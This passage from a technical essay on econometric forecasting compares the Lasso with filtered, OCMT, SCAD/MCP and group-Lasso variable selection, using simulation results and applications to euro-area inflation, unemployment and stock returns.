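
### Filtering the predictors first

Tonini and colleagues propose removing the persistence before selection:

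1. Fit a small time-series model to each predictor, explaining it by its own past values and past shocks (an ARMA model), and keep the residual.
2. Run the Lasso on these residuals together with past values of the outcome.

The residuals are the unpredictable part of each series, so chance correlations between them are about as small as in independent data. The past outcomes make up for what the filter removes. Suppose the outcome is βx plus noise, and both x and the noise carry over the same share φ. Writing u for the fresh shock in x and ω for the one in the noise, a line of algebra gives

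$$y_t=\beta x_t+\varepsilon_t=\beta u_t+\phi\,y_{t-1}+\omega_t$$

The coefficient on the shock is the original β, and last period's outcome replaces everything older. When the predictors differ in persistence, past outcomes can only approximate this older part.

In one set of simulations, Tonini and colleagues used 150 observations and 150 candidate predictors, ten of which belonged in the true model, and chose λ by BIC. The last column shows the filtered method's root mean squared forecast error divided by the ordinary Lasso's.

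| φ | Useless predictors selected, Lasso | Useless, filtered | Real predictors selected, Lasso | Real, filtered | Forecast error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 0.99 |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 93.6% | 97.9% | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 13.7% | 1.5% | 87.3% | 96.9% | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 12.3% | 1.6% | 85.3% | 96.3% | 0.65 |

At a persistence of φ = 0.9, the ordinary Lasso selected about 19 useless predictors and the filtered version about two. Adding the past outcomes to the ordinary Lasso lowered its error by only 4% at this persistence, so they do not explain the filtered version's gain in accuracy on their own. The ordinary Lasso also selects better with a much longer sample. With 1,500 observations and 50 candidates, it selected only about 2% of the useless predictors even at φ = 0.95.

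Filtering removes persistence but not the movements that predictors share. When a common factor drove all 75 candidate predictors, the filtered Lasso still selected 13% of the useless ones, compared with 32% for the ordinary Lasso.

Tonini and colleagues then forecast euro-area consumer prices from 309 monthly series covering 1997 to 2018. The outcome was average inflation over the next 12 or 24 months minus current inflation. They re-estimated every model each month on a rolling 120-month window, using revised data. The benchmark used only past values of the outcome.

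| | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Average number selected, Lasso | 65.8 | 62.2 |
| Average number selected, filtered Lasso | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| Error relative to the benchmark, Lasso | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Error relative to the benchmark, filtered Lasso | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Filtering helped more by correcting the Lasso's weaknesses than by finding new predictive power. At 12 months, the filtered Lasso's lead over the benchmark is small and not statistically significant. Using BIC, which is lenient with 320 candidates, may also have made the ordinary Lasso less accurate, and a stricter rule might have closed part of the gap. Selecting few predictors did not ensure accuracy. A rival method that filters all the series with a single model, fitted to the regression errors, selected only 2.5 and 5.6 predictors on average, and its forecast errors were 38% and 44% above the benchmark's.

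The filtered Lasso selected almost nothing but consumer price indices. For the 12-month horizon, it selected the index for goods at 86% of the 120 forecast dates, followed by industrial goods (48%), services (41%), all items excluding tobacco (33%) and the overall French index (24%). Goods prices also led at 24 months, with 85%. No other predictor was selected at even half of the dates. Consecutive windows share 119 of their 120 months, so even the 86% is weak evidence of how often the method would select goods prices in a fresh sample. At a few dates around the financial crisis, the method suddenly selected many predictors from several other categories.

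### Trending predictors that belong together

As φ approaches one, the standard deviation in the formula grows without limit. When φ equals one, the series is a random walk, which has no average to return to, and the correlation between two unrelated random walks does not shrink as the sample grows. Forecasters therefore usually convert trending series into changes or growth rates before using the Lasso.

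Converting series from levels to changes can discard a useful relation between the levels. Two interest rates may each wander without limit while the gap between them keeps returning to the same average. Econometricians call such series cointegrated. If the gap forecasts the outcome, a regression on levels needs both rates, with coefficients of opposite sign.

*Cointegrated Regressors* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows why the Lasso handles this case badly. Suppose B is a random walk with steps of variance one, and A equals B plus a gap that also has variance one and no persistence. The outcome is 0.5 times the gap plus noise, which equals 0.5A − 0.5B plus noise. Over 600 periods, A and B each have a standard deviation of about 10. On standardised predictors, the penalty on this pair of coefficients is therefore about λ(0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 10λ. Entering the gap as a single predictor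 gives the same forecast with a penalty of 0.5λ, about one-twentieth as large.

If the gap between A and B were entered as a single predictor, Lasso would select it at any λ below 0.5. When A and B are entered separately in levels, Lasso selects A only once λ falls to 0.05, and A remains the only one of the two selected, with a coefficient of at most 0.0025, until λ falls to 0.025. Below 0.025 Lasso selects B as well, and only then can the forecast make real use of the gap. But at λ = 0.025 Lasso would also select more than half of all useless predictors, because the covariance of an ordinary useless predictor with the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 here. More data does not help, because this standard deviation and the λ at which B enters both shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

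Unlike with close substitutes, the information here is in the difference between the two series, and dropping either one loses it.

According to Chen and colleagues, leaving the predictors unstandardised does not help, because the λ needed to control the random walks would then remove the predictors without trends. They recommend SCAD and MCP, which penalise a large coefficient on a trending series no more than a moderate one. In a simulation with 300 observations and 300 candidate predictors, they tried every λ on a grid from 0.001 to 1. At its best λ, the Lasso's squared forecast error was more than 1.7 times that of least squares on the true predictors, while the best SCAD and MCP errors were close to that of least squares. A forecaster who already suspects which series move together can take the simpler option of adding the gap between them as a candidate predictor.

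In their application, they forecast the euro-area unemployment rate one to three months ahead, using levels rather than changes. The candidate predictors were the previous month's unemployment rate and 37 other series. Their tests found cointegration among the production, price and confidence series. They chose λ by cross-validation on consecutive blocks of time. On average, the Lasso selected 2.2 of the 37 series, nearly all of them confidence indicators. SCAD selected 7.9 and MCP 7.6, spread over financial markets, production, prices and confidence.

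The table gives root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for 2010 to 2025 with 120-month windows. The benchmark is whichever of three simple forecasts (no change, continued drift or an autoregression) proved best in hindsight.

| Horizon | Best benchmark | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.096 | 0.105 | 0.087 | 0.086 |
| 2 months | 0.166 | 0.178 | 0.140 | 0.144 |
| 3 months | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.221 | 0.214 |

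Across 18 combinations of test period, window length and horizon, SCAD and MCP always beat the best benchmark, and the Lasso did so in eight. Adding 330 series, mostly for individual countries, raised the Lasso's error in all 18, although the lowest error among the five penalised methods fell in 12. (The other two methods are versions of SCAD and MCP that also cap the total penalty.)

This fits the theory, but the short list alone does not prove that the Lasso dropped useful predictors, because nobody knows which ones belong in the model. The coefficient on last month's unemployment should be close to one, and shrinking it may account for part of the Lasso's error. The comparison did not include post-Lasso, which would remove that bias by re-estimating the coefficients without the penalty.

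Filtering each series by its own past protects against chance correlation but discards much of the information in a gap that closes slowly. Keeping the levels preserves that information but leaves the persistence in place.

### Old data when effects change

A forecaster who suspects effects have changed can give old observations less weight, for example by multiplying each period's outcome and predictors by 0.95 for every period that has since passed. The estimates then reflect current effects better but are noisier. With a factor of 0.95, even a very long sample gives coefficients about as noisy as those from 20 equally weighted observations.

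Chudik, Pesaran and Sharifvaghefi (2023), in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability*, argue for weighting all observations equally when selecting predictors, and giving older observations less weight only when estimating the selected predictors' coefficients. Selection only has to establish that a predictor's average effect over the sample is not zero, but this takes all the available data when there are many useless candidates that might look good by chance. Once only a few predictors remain, it may be worth accepting some extra noise in their coefficients to give recent data more weight.

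Their selection method is one covariate at a time multiple testing, or OCMT:

1. Regress the outcome on each candidate separately and compute its t-statistic.
2. Keep every candidate whose t-statistic exceeds, in absolute value, the same normal threshold as in the theory-based penalty, Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2p), with α as the nominal size of the test. For 40 candidates and α = 0.05 this is 3.2.
3. Estimate one least-squares regression on all the predictors kept, with lower weights on old data if desired.

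OCMT tests each predictor separately, so it does not need the irrepresentable condition. But it also selects every good proxy for a real predictor. In the earlier example, where R was useless but correlated with P and Q, OCMT would keep all three, and least squares would then give R a coefficient near zero. The theory requires the number of such proxies to grow more slowly than the square root of the sample size.

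Under that approach, OCMT selects the predictors with non-zero average effects, and no pure noise, with a probability approaching one, even if the effects shift over time. But equal weighting will usually miss a predictor whose effect reverses so that its average is zero, such as one with a coefficient of 0.5 in the first half of the sample and −0.5 in the second. The proof also excludes real predictors whose correlation with the outcome happens to cancel out, which a one-at-a-time test cannot detect.

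Chudik and colleagues simulated data in which the effects of four real predictors, and the correlations among all candidates, changed during the sample. The next table gives mean squared forecast errors for 200 observations and 100 candidates. The light scheme averages forecasts over several weighting factors from 0.975 to one, and the heavy scheme averages them over factors from 0.95 to one.

| Weights on old data | OCMT, weights in estimation only | OCMT, weights in selection too | Lasso |
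|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 30.7 | 30.7 | 31.8 |
| Light | 29.0 | 31.1 | 31.5 |
| Heavy | 30.0 | 40.9 | 34.6 |

With equal weights, both methods selected 85% of the real predictors, but OCMT kept 4.2 predictors on average and the Lasso kept 16.6. The advice about weights does not fully apply to the Lasso. When Chudik and colleagues selected predictors with the Lasso on equally weighted data and re-estimated on weighted data, the forecasts were generally worse than when they used the Lasso with weighted data for both steps.

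They then compared the methods on monthly returns of 28 Dow Jones stocks, with 40 candidate predictors, and on output growth in 33 countries, with up to 15 candidates and current growth always included. The errors below are equally weighted mean squared errors, and their units differ between returns and growth.

| Forecast | Error, OCMT | Error, Lasso | Number selected, OCMT | Number selected, Lasso |
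|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, one month ahead | 61.23 | 61.85 | 0.07 | 1.7 |
| Output growth, one year ahead | 11.25 | 11.21 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Output growth, two years ahead | 9.92 | 10.15 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

For stock returns, OCMT had a lower error than the Lasso for 23 of the 28 stocks. Chudik and colleagues call this lead highly significant, but with equal weights the test statistic is only −1.53, short of the usual 1.96 in absolute value. It is −2.96 when older data get slightly less weight. OCMT also selected no predictors in at least 93% of its forecasts, so those forecasts were the historical average return or a weighted version of it. Its success here is mostly evidence that monthly returns are hard to predict. Giving older data slightly less weight in the selection raised OCMT's error from 61.6 to 68.1. For output growth one year ahead, the same change raised it only from 10.8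 to 10.9.

The evidence for the Lasso is strongest in the one-year growth forecasts. Its error was lower than OCMT's in 20 of the 33 countries, significantly in three, and OCMT was not significantly better in any. For the advanced economies, the Lasso's mean squared error was 4% lower with equal weights and 7% lower with light weights. A test strict enough to select almost nothing will leave out weak predictors that together improve the forecast. At two years, OCMT was ahead in 24 countries, and its overall lead was significant. Still, none of the methods significantly beat a simple autoregression with light weights.

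### Predictors left out of a risk forecast

Weak predictors are even harder to select when the forecast concerns rare events. Expected shortfall is the average outcome in the worst cases, such as average GDP growth in the worst 10% of quarters. Du, Escanciano and Pei (2026), in *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall*, forecast it one quarter ahead for the G7 economies. They penalised 60 macro-financial predictors but not the last four growth rates, which they also included.

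They first estimated q, the level below which growth falls 10% of the time, and then replaced growth y with

$$y^*=q+10\,\min(y-q,\,0)$$

If q is right, the average of y* equals the expected shortfall, so a Lasso on y* gives the forecast. In nine quarters out of ten y* equals q, and in the other it multiplies the shortfall by ten. An initial sample of 154 quarters contains only about 15 of these multiplied shortfalls, so a predictor has to be very strong to stand out.

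For the United States, the Lasso selected none of the 60 macro-financial predictors at any of the 70 forecast dates from 2002 to 2019. Du and colleagues tested whether the errors of the growth-only forecast were related to a financial conditions index, investment growth and the term spread (the gap between long and short interest rates). They first removed the part of each indicator that past growth explains, so that small errors in the estimated forecast would not distort the test. In their simulations, a conventional test without this step rejected correct models up to 40% of the time at a nominal 5% level. The corrected test rejected the US growth-only forecast with a p-value of 0.0009, or 0.012 after adjustment for 14 tests across countries and models.

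A small model with only these three indicators as candidates reduced the US squared error, measured on y*, by 3.31%. It also did better than the growth-only model in Canada, Germany, Britain and France. Du and colleagues call these results exploratory because they picked the indicators after seeing the tests on the same data. The US evidence is also limited, since growth fell below the estimated q in only five of the 70 quarters.

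Loosening the penalty would not necessarily have produced the same gains. In Germany the Lasso did select macro-financial predictors, 16 on average, and its forecasts were worse than those based on past growth alone. Its forecasts were also worse in Britain and Italy, where it selected four or five predictors. The larger model improved the forecast only in Japan.

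## How the group Lasso selects predictors for several outcomes at once

The group Lasso can select one set of predictors for several outcomes, such as a central bank's forecasts of inflation, output and unemployment, and still estimate separate coefficients for each. This works well for predictors that matter to most of the outcomes, because a predictor too weak to detect in the data on one outcome may be detectable when several depend on it. But it can make a predictor that matters to only one outcome harder to find.

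### Two uses of groups

*A Selective Review of Group Selection in High-Dimensional Models* (Huang, Breheny and Ma, 2012) traces the group Lasso to a 1999 proposal by Bakin, which Yuan and Lin developed further in 2006. A group often consists of related predictors for a single outcome. *An algorithm for the multivariate group lasso with covariance estimation* (Wilms and Croux, 2015) gives the example of all lagged values of one time series. With 20 series and four lagged values of each, the 80 coefficients form 20 groups, and the group Lasso selects whole series instead of individual lags.

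With several outcomes, a group can instead be one predictor's coefficients across all of them. In a table of coefficients with a row for each predictor and a column for each outcome, the group Lasso keeps or drops whole rows, so it selects the same predictors for every outcome. A forecaster can also group across both lags and outcomes. Four lags of a series, used to forecast three outcomes, then form one group of 12 coefficients.

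Economists have long estimated such systems of equations together as "seemingly unrelated regressions". Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2010) point out in *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity* that this classical method links the equations through their correlated errors and needs at least as many observations as predictors. Shared selection instead links the equations through the predictors they have in common, and works even with more predictors than observations.

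### The rule for keeping a row

With K outcomes and p predictors, the coefficients minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t\Big(y_{k,t+h}-\beta_{0k}-\sum_{j}\beta_{jk}x_{j,t}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}\|\beta_j\|,\qquad \|\beta_j\|=\sqrt{\beta_{j1}^2+\dots+\beta_{jK}^2}$$

where βⱼ is predictor j's row of coefficients and ‖βⱼ‖ is its length. With a single outcome the length is just |βⱼ|, and this is the ordinary Lasso.

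If the predictors are standardised and uncorrelated in the sample, the problem again splits up, now into one problem per row. Let b be the row of a predictor's covariances with the K outcomes, which are also its least-squares coefficients. Its group-Lasso row minimises

$$\tfrac12\|\beta-b\|^2+\lambda\|\beta\|$$

By the same argument as for a single coefficient, the row stays at zero unless ‖b‖ exceeds λ. If the solution is not zero, the derivative must vanish:

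$$\beta-b+\lambda\frac{\beta}{\|\beta\|}=0$$

This makes β point in the same direction as b, with a length of ‖b‖ − λ. The two cases together give

$$\hat\beta=\max\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\|b\|},\,0\right)b$$

This is soft thresholding applied to the length of the row, so all the row's coefficients shrink by the same factor. A row of (0.40, 0.30) has a length of 0.50, so at λ = 0.2 the factor is 0.6 and the row becomes (0.24, 0.18). The length doesn't depend on the signs of the coefficients, so a predictor that raises one outcome and lowers another is as easy to select as one that raises both.

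With correlated predictors, the same condition applies to each predictor's covariances with the residuals. These covariances form a vector whose length is exactly λ if the predictor is selected and at most λ if it is not.

### Why a whole row enters at once

In an example with three uncorrelated predictors and two outcomes, the rows of least-squares coefficients are (0.40, 0.30) for A, (0.24, 0.18) for B and (0.28, 0.03) for C. The rows have lengths 0.50, 0.30 and 0.28, and each predictor enters the model when λ falls below the length of its row.

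| λ | Group Lasso, both outcomes | Separate Lasso, first outcome | Separate Lasso, second outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | A | A | none |
| 0.29 | A, B | A | A |
| 0.25 | A, B, C | A, C | A |
| 0.20 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A |
| 0.10 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B |

The group Lasso selects B before C because B has some effect on both outcomes. The separate Lasso for the first outcome selects C before B. When C enters the group Lasso, it also receives a coefficient for the second outcome, although that estimate of 0.03 could easily be noise.

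Zhou and Zhu (2018), in *Group Variable Selection via a Hierarchical Lasso and Its Oracle Property*, explain this by the shape of the penalty. The length of a row has a kink only where all its coefficients are zero. Once one coefficient is 0.3, moving another from zero to 0.01 raises the length by only about 0.00017, whereas it raises the sum of absolute values, which the ordinary Lasso penalizes, by 0.01. Almost any covariance with the residual is therefore enough to make the second coefficient nonzero. The row's small coefficients do little harm to the forecast, but the selection of a predictor is no evidence that it helps to forecast every outcome.

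When predictors are correlated, rows can leave the selected set again as λ falls, just as single predictors can in the ordinary Lasso. The coefficients no longer follow straight lines between changes in the selected set, because each row's direction can change with λ. Software therefore usually solves the problem on a grid of λ values, updating one row at a time.

### Shared effects and isolated effects

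How much shared selection helps depends on how it treats noise. Suppose that the predictors are uncorrelated, the errors of different outcomes are independent, and every coefficient has a standard error of 0.1. For a useless predictor, the squared length of its row of K estimated coefficients, divided by 0.1², follows a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom. *Taking Advantage of Sparsity in Multi-Task Learning* (Lounici, Pontil and colleagues, 2009) uses the same fact to set λ in its proofs.

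In the next table, λ is set so that the group Lasso selects one useless predictor in 100. The third column shows how large a predictor's estimates must be for it to be selected if they are equally large for all outcomes. The fourth shows how large the estimate must be if only one differs from zero.

| Outcomes | λ | Estimate needed in every outcome | Estimate needed in a single outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
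| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.57 |

As outcomes are added, noise lengthens the row of a useless predictor, so λ has to rise to keep it out. If the forecaster moved from one outcome to four and left λ at 0.26, about 16% of the useless predictors would be selected. But if a predictor affects all K outcomes equally, its row grows in proportion to √K, faster than the required λ, so each effect can be smaller and still get the predictor selected. A predictor that affects only one outcome gets no added length from its effects on the others, yet it has to pass the higher λ that their noise requires.

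The same trade-off affects how often a predictor is selected. A predictor with a true effect of 0.2 on every outcome is selected 28% of the time with one outcome, 78% with four and almost always with sixteen. A predictor with a true effect of 0.4 on only one outcome is selected 92% of the time when that outcome is analysed alone, 78% with three others and 46% with fifteen others.

Separate Lassos also need a stricter threshold if the forecaster combines their lists, because a useless predictor could enter any of them. To let only one in 100 useless predictors into the combined list, the threshold must be 0.30 for four outcomes and 0.34 for sixteen. For isolated effects with sixteen outcomes, the group Lasso's threshold of 0.57 should therefore be compared with 0.34, and it is still much higher.

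Sharing also reduces the bias in the forecasts when effects are equal. The penalty reduces the length of the row by λ, which takes λ/√K off each coefficient. At the thresholds in the table, the squared bias per outcome falls from 0.066 with one outcome to 0.033 with four and 0.020 with sixteen.

The scikit-learn example *Joint feature selection with multi-task Lasso* fits this arithmetic. It simulates 100 observations on 30 predictors and 40 outcomes, with five relevant predictors whose effects vary in a wave across the outcomes. The separate Lassos use a λ of 0.5, so they tend to drop a relevant predictor for outcomes where its effect is small. The group Lasso uses a λ of 1.0, but an effect of 0.16 in every outcome would be enough to reach it. The example describes shared selection as more stable, but it does not measure stability because it uses one simulated data set and one penalty weight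 for each method.

### The cost of searching many candidates

The 2010 paper by Lounici and colleagues turns the advantage of sharing into a guarantee about accuracy. If s predictors matter for at least one outcome, the average squared error in the fitted values is at most of the order

$$\frac{\sigma^2 s}{n}\left(1+\frac{A\ln p}{K}\right)$$

where A is a constant. The 1 in brackets represents the cost of estimating s coefficients for each outcome, and the second term the cost of finding the right predictors among p candidates. The outcomes share that search. With 1,000 candidates, ln p is 6.9, so (ln p)/K falls from 6.9 with one outcome to 0.43 with sixteen. Once K is well above ln p, extra candidates add almost nothing to the bound, even if they far outnumber the observations.

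The gain is limited because adding outcomes never removes the error from estimating the coefficients. A separate Lasso for each outcome has an error of the order σ²s(ln p)/n, so sharing can improve the bound by at most a factor of about ln p. The 2009 paper reported a larger gain, by a factor of K, but it compared two upper bounds, either of which could be loose. In 2010, Lounici and colleagues also proved lower bounds on the ordinary Lasso's error. In some important cases, these are higher than the group Lasso's upper bound, which is much better evidence of a real advantage.

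The result assumes normal errors that are independent over time and across outcomes. The 2010 paper extends the analysis to errors with a finite fourth moment, which rules out some very fat-tailed distributions. In 2009, Lounici and colleagues had assumed only a finite variance, and their bound then still depended on the number of candidates, no matter how many outcomes there were. These assumptions matter for financial returns, which often take extreme values.

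Here too, the fit can be accurate even when the selected set is wrong. Lounici and colleagues say that selecting every predictor with a non-zero row works poorly in practice, because the resulting set is typically too large. They proved that dropping the rows with smaller norms afterwards recovers the right set with high probability, if the true non-zero rows have large enough norms and the predictors are nearly uncorrelated. With five relevant predictors, every correlation between predictors has to be below 0.029, a condition that hardly any economic data set would meet.

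### Why identical effects may bring no gain

Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2011), in *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression*, asked how much data the group Lasso needs to select exactly the predictors that matter for at least one outcome. For independent normal predictors and strong enough effects, it succeeds in large samples if

$$n>2\psi\ln(p-s)$$

and fails if n is below this limit. To find ψ, scale every real row to a length of one and add up the squares of the rows' components in some common direction. ψ is the largest such sum over all directions. If all the rows point the same way, ψ equals s, and sharing has no advantage over separate Lassos. If they spread evenly over K perpendicular directions, ψ is s/K and the group Lasso needs only a K-th of the data.

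This result differs from the worked example, in which equal effects benefit most, because useless predictors are selected for a different reason. In the worked example, they are selected because of noise in the outcomes, which partly averages out across outcomes. In Obozinski and colleagues' theory, the cause is mainly the signal that shrinkage leaves in the residuals. When every predictor affects the outcomes in the same proportions, this leftover signal is the same in every residual up to scale, so more outcomes add no information about it.

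The earlier example with P, Q and R shows how different directions can help. The outcome was P + Q, and the ordinary Lasso selected the useless predictor R because it had a correlation of 0.6 with both P and Q. If a second outcome, P − Q, is added, the group Lasso shrinks the row of P, (1, 1), and the row of Q, (1, −1), each by a length of λ. This leaves λ(P + Q)/√2 in the first residual and λ(P − Q)/√2 in the second. R's covariances with these residuals are 0.85λ and zero, so its row of covariances has a length of 0.85λ. This is below the λ needed to enter, so the group Lasso never selects R. If the second outcome were also P + Q, the row would have a length of 1.2λ and the group Lasso would select R.

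Obozinski and colleagues tested their theory in simulations with two outcomes and 2,048 candidate predictors, 22 of them real. The theory implies that the group Lasso needs about 335 observations when the two outcomes have identical coefficients, and about 168 when the real predictors are evenly split between two groups whose pairs of coefficients point in perpendicular directions. In the simulations, the group Lasso found the right set of predictors half the time at roughly the predicted sample sizes. Separate Lassos needed at least 300 observations in every case.

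The worked example is the more relevant guide to a forecasting problem when the effects are weak relative to the noise, as economic effects often are. When the effects are strong and the outcomes all follow the same business cycle, the gain in selection could be small.

If each outcome depends on different predictors, this theory predicts that the group Lasso has no advantage over separate Lassos, and no disadvantage either as long as the real predictors are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, separate Lassos can need less data. The theory also assumes that the effects are strong enough to detect, so it leaves out the extra noise that an isolated weak effect has to overcome.

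### When the groups are wrong

Partial overlap is riskier under a different penalty, λ times the sum of the largest absolute coefficient in each row. Negahban and Wainwright (2009, *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*) studied this penalty for two outcomes with the same number of relevant predictors, using independent normal predictors. The table shows how much data this penalty needs, as a multiple of what separate Lassos need.

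| Share of relevant predictors in common | Shared effects equal in size | Shared effects differing by more than λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One third | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Two thirds | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| All | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Sharing therefore helps only if more than two thirds of the relevant predictors overlap and their effects are nearly equal in absolute size. If the sizes differ by more than λ, sharing never beats separate Lassos. Simulations with 128 to 512 candidate predictors and nearly equal effects closely matched the theory.

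The ordinary group Lasso can also do badly when the groups do not match the pattern of non-zero coefficients. Huang and Zhang (2009), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, simulated one outcome with 192 observations, very little noise and 512 coefficients, 64 of them non-zero. When the non-zero coefficients filled 16 groups of four, the group Lasso's coefficient error was 4% of the length of the true coefficient vector, against 34% for the Lasso. When they were scattered over 16 groups of sixteen, so that three quarters of the coefficients in those groups were zero, the group Lasso's error was 67% and the Lasso's 36%. These figures come from single simulated data sets, but averages over 100 runs gave the same ranking.

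For shared selection, the second case corresponds to sixteen outcomes where each relevant predictor affects only four. A forecaster who suspects this pattern could split the outcomes into smaller sets that are likely to have the same predictors.

### Outcome scaling and correlated errors

The objective adds up squared errors across outcomes, so the outcomes' units affect which predictors are selected. If one of the four outcomes in the example is multiplied by ten, say by a change of units, its covariances and their standard errors also become ten times as large. Selecting only one in 100 useless predictors then requires a λ of about 2.6, and the selection depends almost entirely on the rescaled outcome. A predictor that affects only the other three would need an estimated covariance of about 1.5 with each to be selected, compared with 0.21 before.

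Forecasters can avoid this by dividing each outcome by its standard deviation in the estimation sample, but this scaling still affects how much each outcome counts. Two outcomes with the same total variance can have different amounts of noise, and the noisier one then adds more to the length of the rows of useless predictors. Dividing by an estimate of the noise standard deviation instead would equalise the noise but give more weight to outcomes that are easy to predict. A forecaster who cares most about one outcome could give it a larger scale.

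Selecting predictors jointly helps less when the outcomes' forecast errors are correlated, because the outcomes then provide less independent evidence. Forecasts of inflation eleven and twelve months ahead, for example, have nearly the same errors. With four outcomes and λ = 0.36, the group Lasso selects 1% of useless predictors if the errors are independent, about 3% if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, and 7% if the errors are identical. With identical errors, λ must rise to 0.52 to bring the share back to 1%, and a shared effect must then reach 0.26 in every outcome to be selected, the same threshold as with one outcome.

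The basic objective also ignores the correlation between the outcomes' errors, which makes some patterns of effects easier to detect than others. Suppose two outcomes have errors with a correlation of 0.9, and each coefficient has a standard error of 0.1. The coefficient rows (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) have the same length. But the sum of the coefficients in the first row is only about two standard errors from zero, while the difference between those in the second is about nine. Most of the noise cancels when one coefficient is subtracted from the other.

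Wilms and Croux account for correlation between the outcomes' errors by weighting the squared errors with the inverse of the error covariance matrix. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the coefficients and estimating that matrix from the residuals, with a Lasso penalty on its off-diagonal entries. In simulations with 50 observations, they report that it "considerably outperforms" the group Lasso without such weights. They judged the methods by the accuracy of the coefficients, so the result is not direct evidence that the selected set is more stable.

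### Groups of different sizes

In shared selection, every predictor's row has K coefficients, so a single λ treats all predictors alike. Groups of lags, however, can differ in size. The estimated coefficients of a useless group of sixteen typically have a Euclidean norm about four times that of a single useless coefficient, so with the same λ the group would be selected much more often. Huang and colleagues recommend multiplying λ by the square root of the group's size.

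This correction is only approximate. In the worked example, the threshold that lets in 1% of useless groups rises from 0.26 for one coefficient to 0.57 for sixteen, a factor of 2.2, while the square-root weight rises by a factor of four. If square-root weights let in 1% of useless groups of four, they let in about 7% of useless single predictors and almost no useless groups of sixteen. In Huang and Zhang's nearly noise-free simulations, however, the method favoured large groups despite these weights. When all the real effects were in groups of one, the group Lasso did worse than the ordinary Lasso.

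The scaling of predictors within a group also matters. Lags of the same series are often highly correlated, and standardising each one separately does not change that. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising the size of the group's combined contribution to the forecast instead of the length of its coefficient vector. The penalty is then the same whether, for example, the forecaster enters two successive values of a series or the latest value and the latest change.

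### Sparse, adaptive and largest-coefficient penalties

The sparse group Lasso allows a predictor to stay in the model for some outcomes and drop out for others. It mixes the two penalties:

$$\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\sum_j\|\beta_j\|+\alpha\sum_j\sum_k|\beta_{jk}|\Big],\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The sparse group Lasso reduces to the group Lasso when α = 0 and to separate Lassos with a common λ when α = 1. For uncorrelated predictors, the solution is found by soft-thresholding each coefficient by αλ and then shortening the remaining row by (1 − α)λ. The next table compares the penalties for predictors A and C at λ = 0.2, with α = 0.5 for the sparse group Lasso.

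| Penalty | A: (0.40, 0.30) | C: (0.28, 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Lassos | (0.20, 0.10) | (0.08, 0) |
| Group Lasso | (0.24, 0.18) | (0.08, 0.01) |
| Sparse group Lasso | (0.22, 0.14) | (0.08, 0) |
| Largest coefficient | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.08, 0.03) |

The sparse group Lasso drops C for the second outcome but keeps it for the first. However, it adds another tuning parameter, α, so the selected set can change with α as well as with λ.

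Obozinski and colleagues instead propose a second step. After the group Lasso selects the predictors, the forecaster re-estimates their coefficients by least squares and drops those whose absolute value is below a cut-off. With 100 observations, four outcomes, ten selected uncorrelated predictors and a noise variance of one, the cut-off is about 0.54, or more than five standard errors. A cut-off that high would remove many coefficients that are useful for forecasting.

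The largest-coefficient penalty selects a row when the sum of its absolute covariances exceeds λ. Raising the row's smaller coefficients then doesn't increase the penalty until they exceed the largest, so the penalty makes A's two coefficients equal and leaves C's doubtful 0.03 unshrunk. Zhou and Zhu warn that this tendency towards equal coefficients can cause serious bias and make forecasts less accurate.

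According to Huang and colleagues, the group Lasso probably shares the ordinary Lasso's tendency to shrink large effects too much and then select useless predictors to compensate. The adaptive group Lasso addresses this by dividing λ by each row's length in a first estimation. At λ = 0.05, a row with a first-stage length of 0.5 has a penalty weight of 0.1, while one with a length of 0.1 has a penalty weight of 0.5. Wilms and Croux take the first estimates from separate Lassos, one for each outcome. If every one of these Lassos sets a row to zero, its penalty becomes infinite and it cannot return, so a weak effect common to many outcomes can be lost before the shared selection begins.

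## How shared selection has worked in forecasting studies

On real data, shared selection has usually forecast about as well as separate Lassos, and sometimes better. On macroeconomic data, however, it has done no better than forecasting each series from its own past. In simulations, it misses fewer relevant predictors than separate Lassos but usually selects more irrelevant ones.

### One set of predictors for nine quantiles

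Li and Sherwood (2025), in *Quantile Predictions for Equity Premium using Penalized Quantile Regression*, forecast nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, of the S&P 500's monthly return in excess of the risk-free rate. (The return has a 10% probability of falling below the 10th percentile.) Each predictor has one coefficient for each quantile, and these nine coefficients form a group. The data contain 24 predictors and 1,141 months, from December 1926 to December 2021.

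The method uses the usual group-Lasso penalty but replaces the squared error with a loss suited to quantiles. For quantile τ, each unit by which the return exceeds the forecast adds τ to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 1 − τ. At the 90th percentile, a forecast that is too low therefore adds nine times as much to the loss as one that is too high by the same amount.

Li and Sherwood justify the grouping with a model in which predictors can affect both the level of the return and its spread:

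$$y=\sum_j\beta_jx_j+\Big(\sum_j\zeta_jx_j\Big)\varepsilon$$

If the spread is positive, predictor j has the coefficient βⱼ + ζⱼq at a given quantile, where q is the same quantile of ε. This coefficient is zero at every quantile if the predictor affects neither level nor spread, and at no more than one quantile otherwise. For example, if ε is standard normal and a predictor affects only the spread, with ζⱼ = 0.5, its coefficient is −0.64 at the 10th percentile, zero at the median and 0.64 at the 90th. Stock variance behaves rather like this in the data. Its coefficient is negative at low quantiles and positive at high ones, and none of the three regressions for the mean return selected it.

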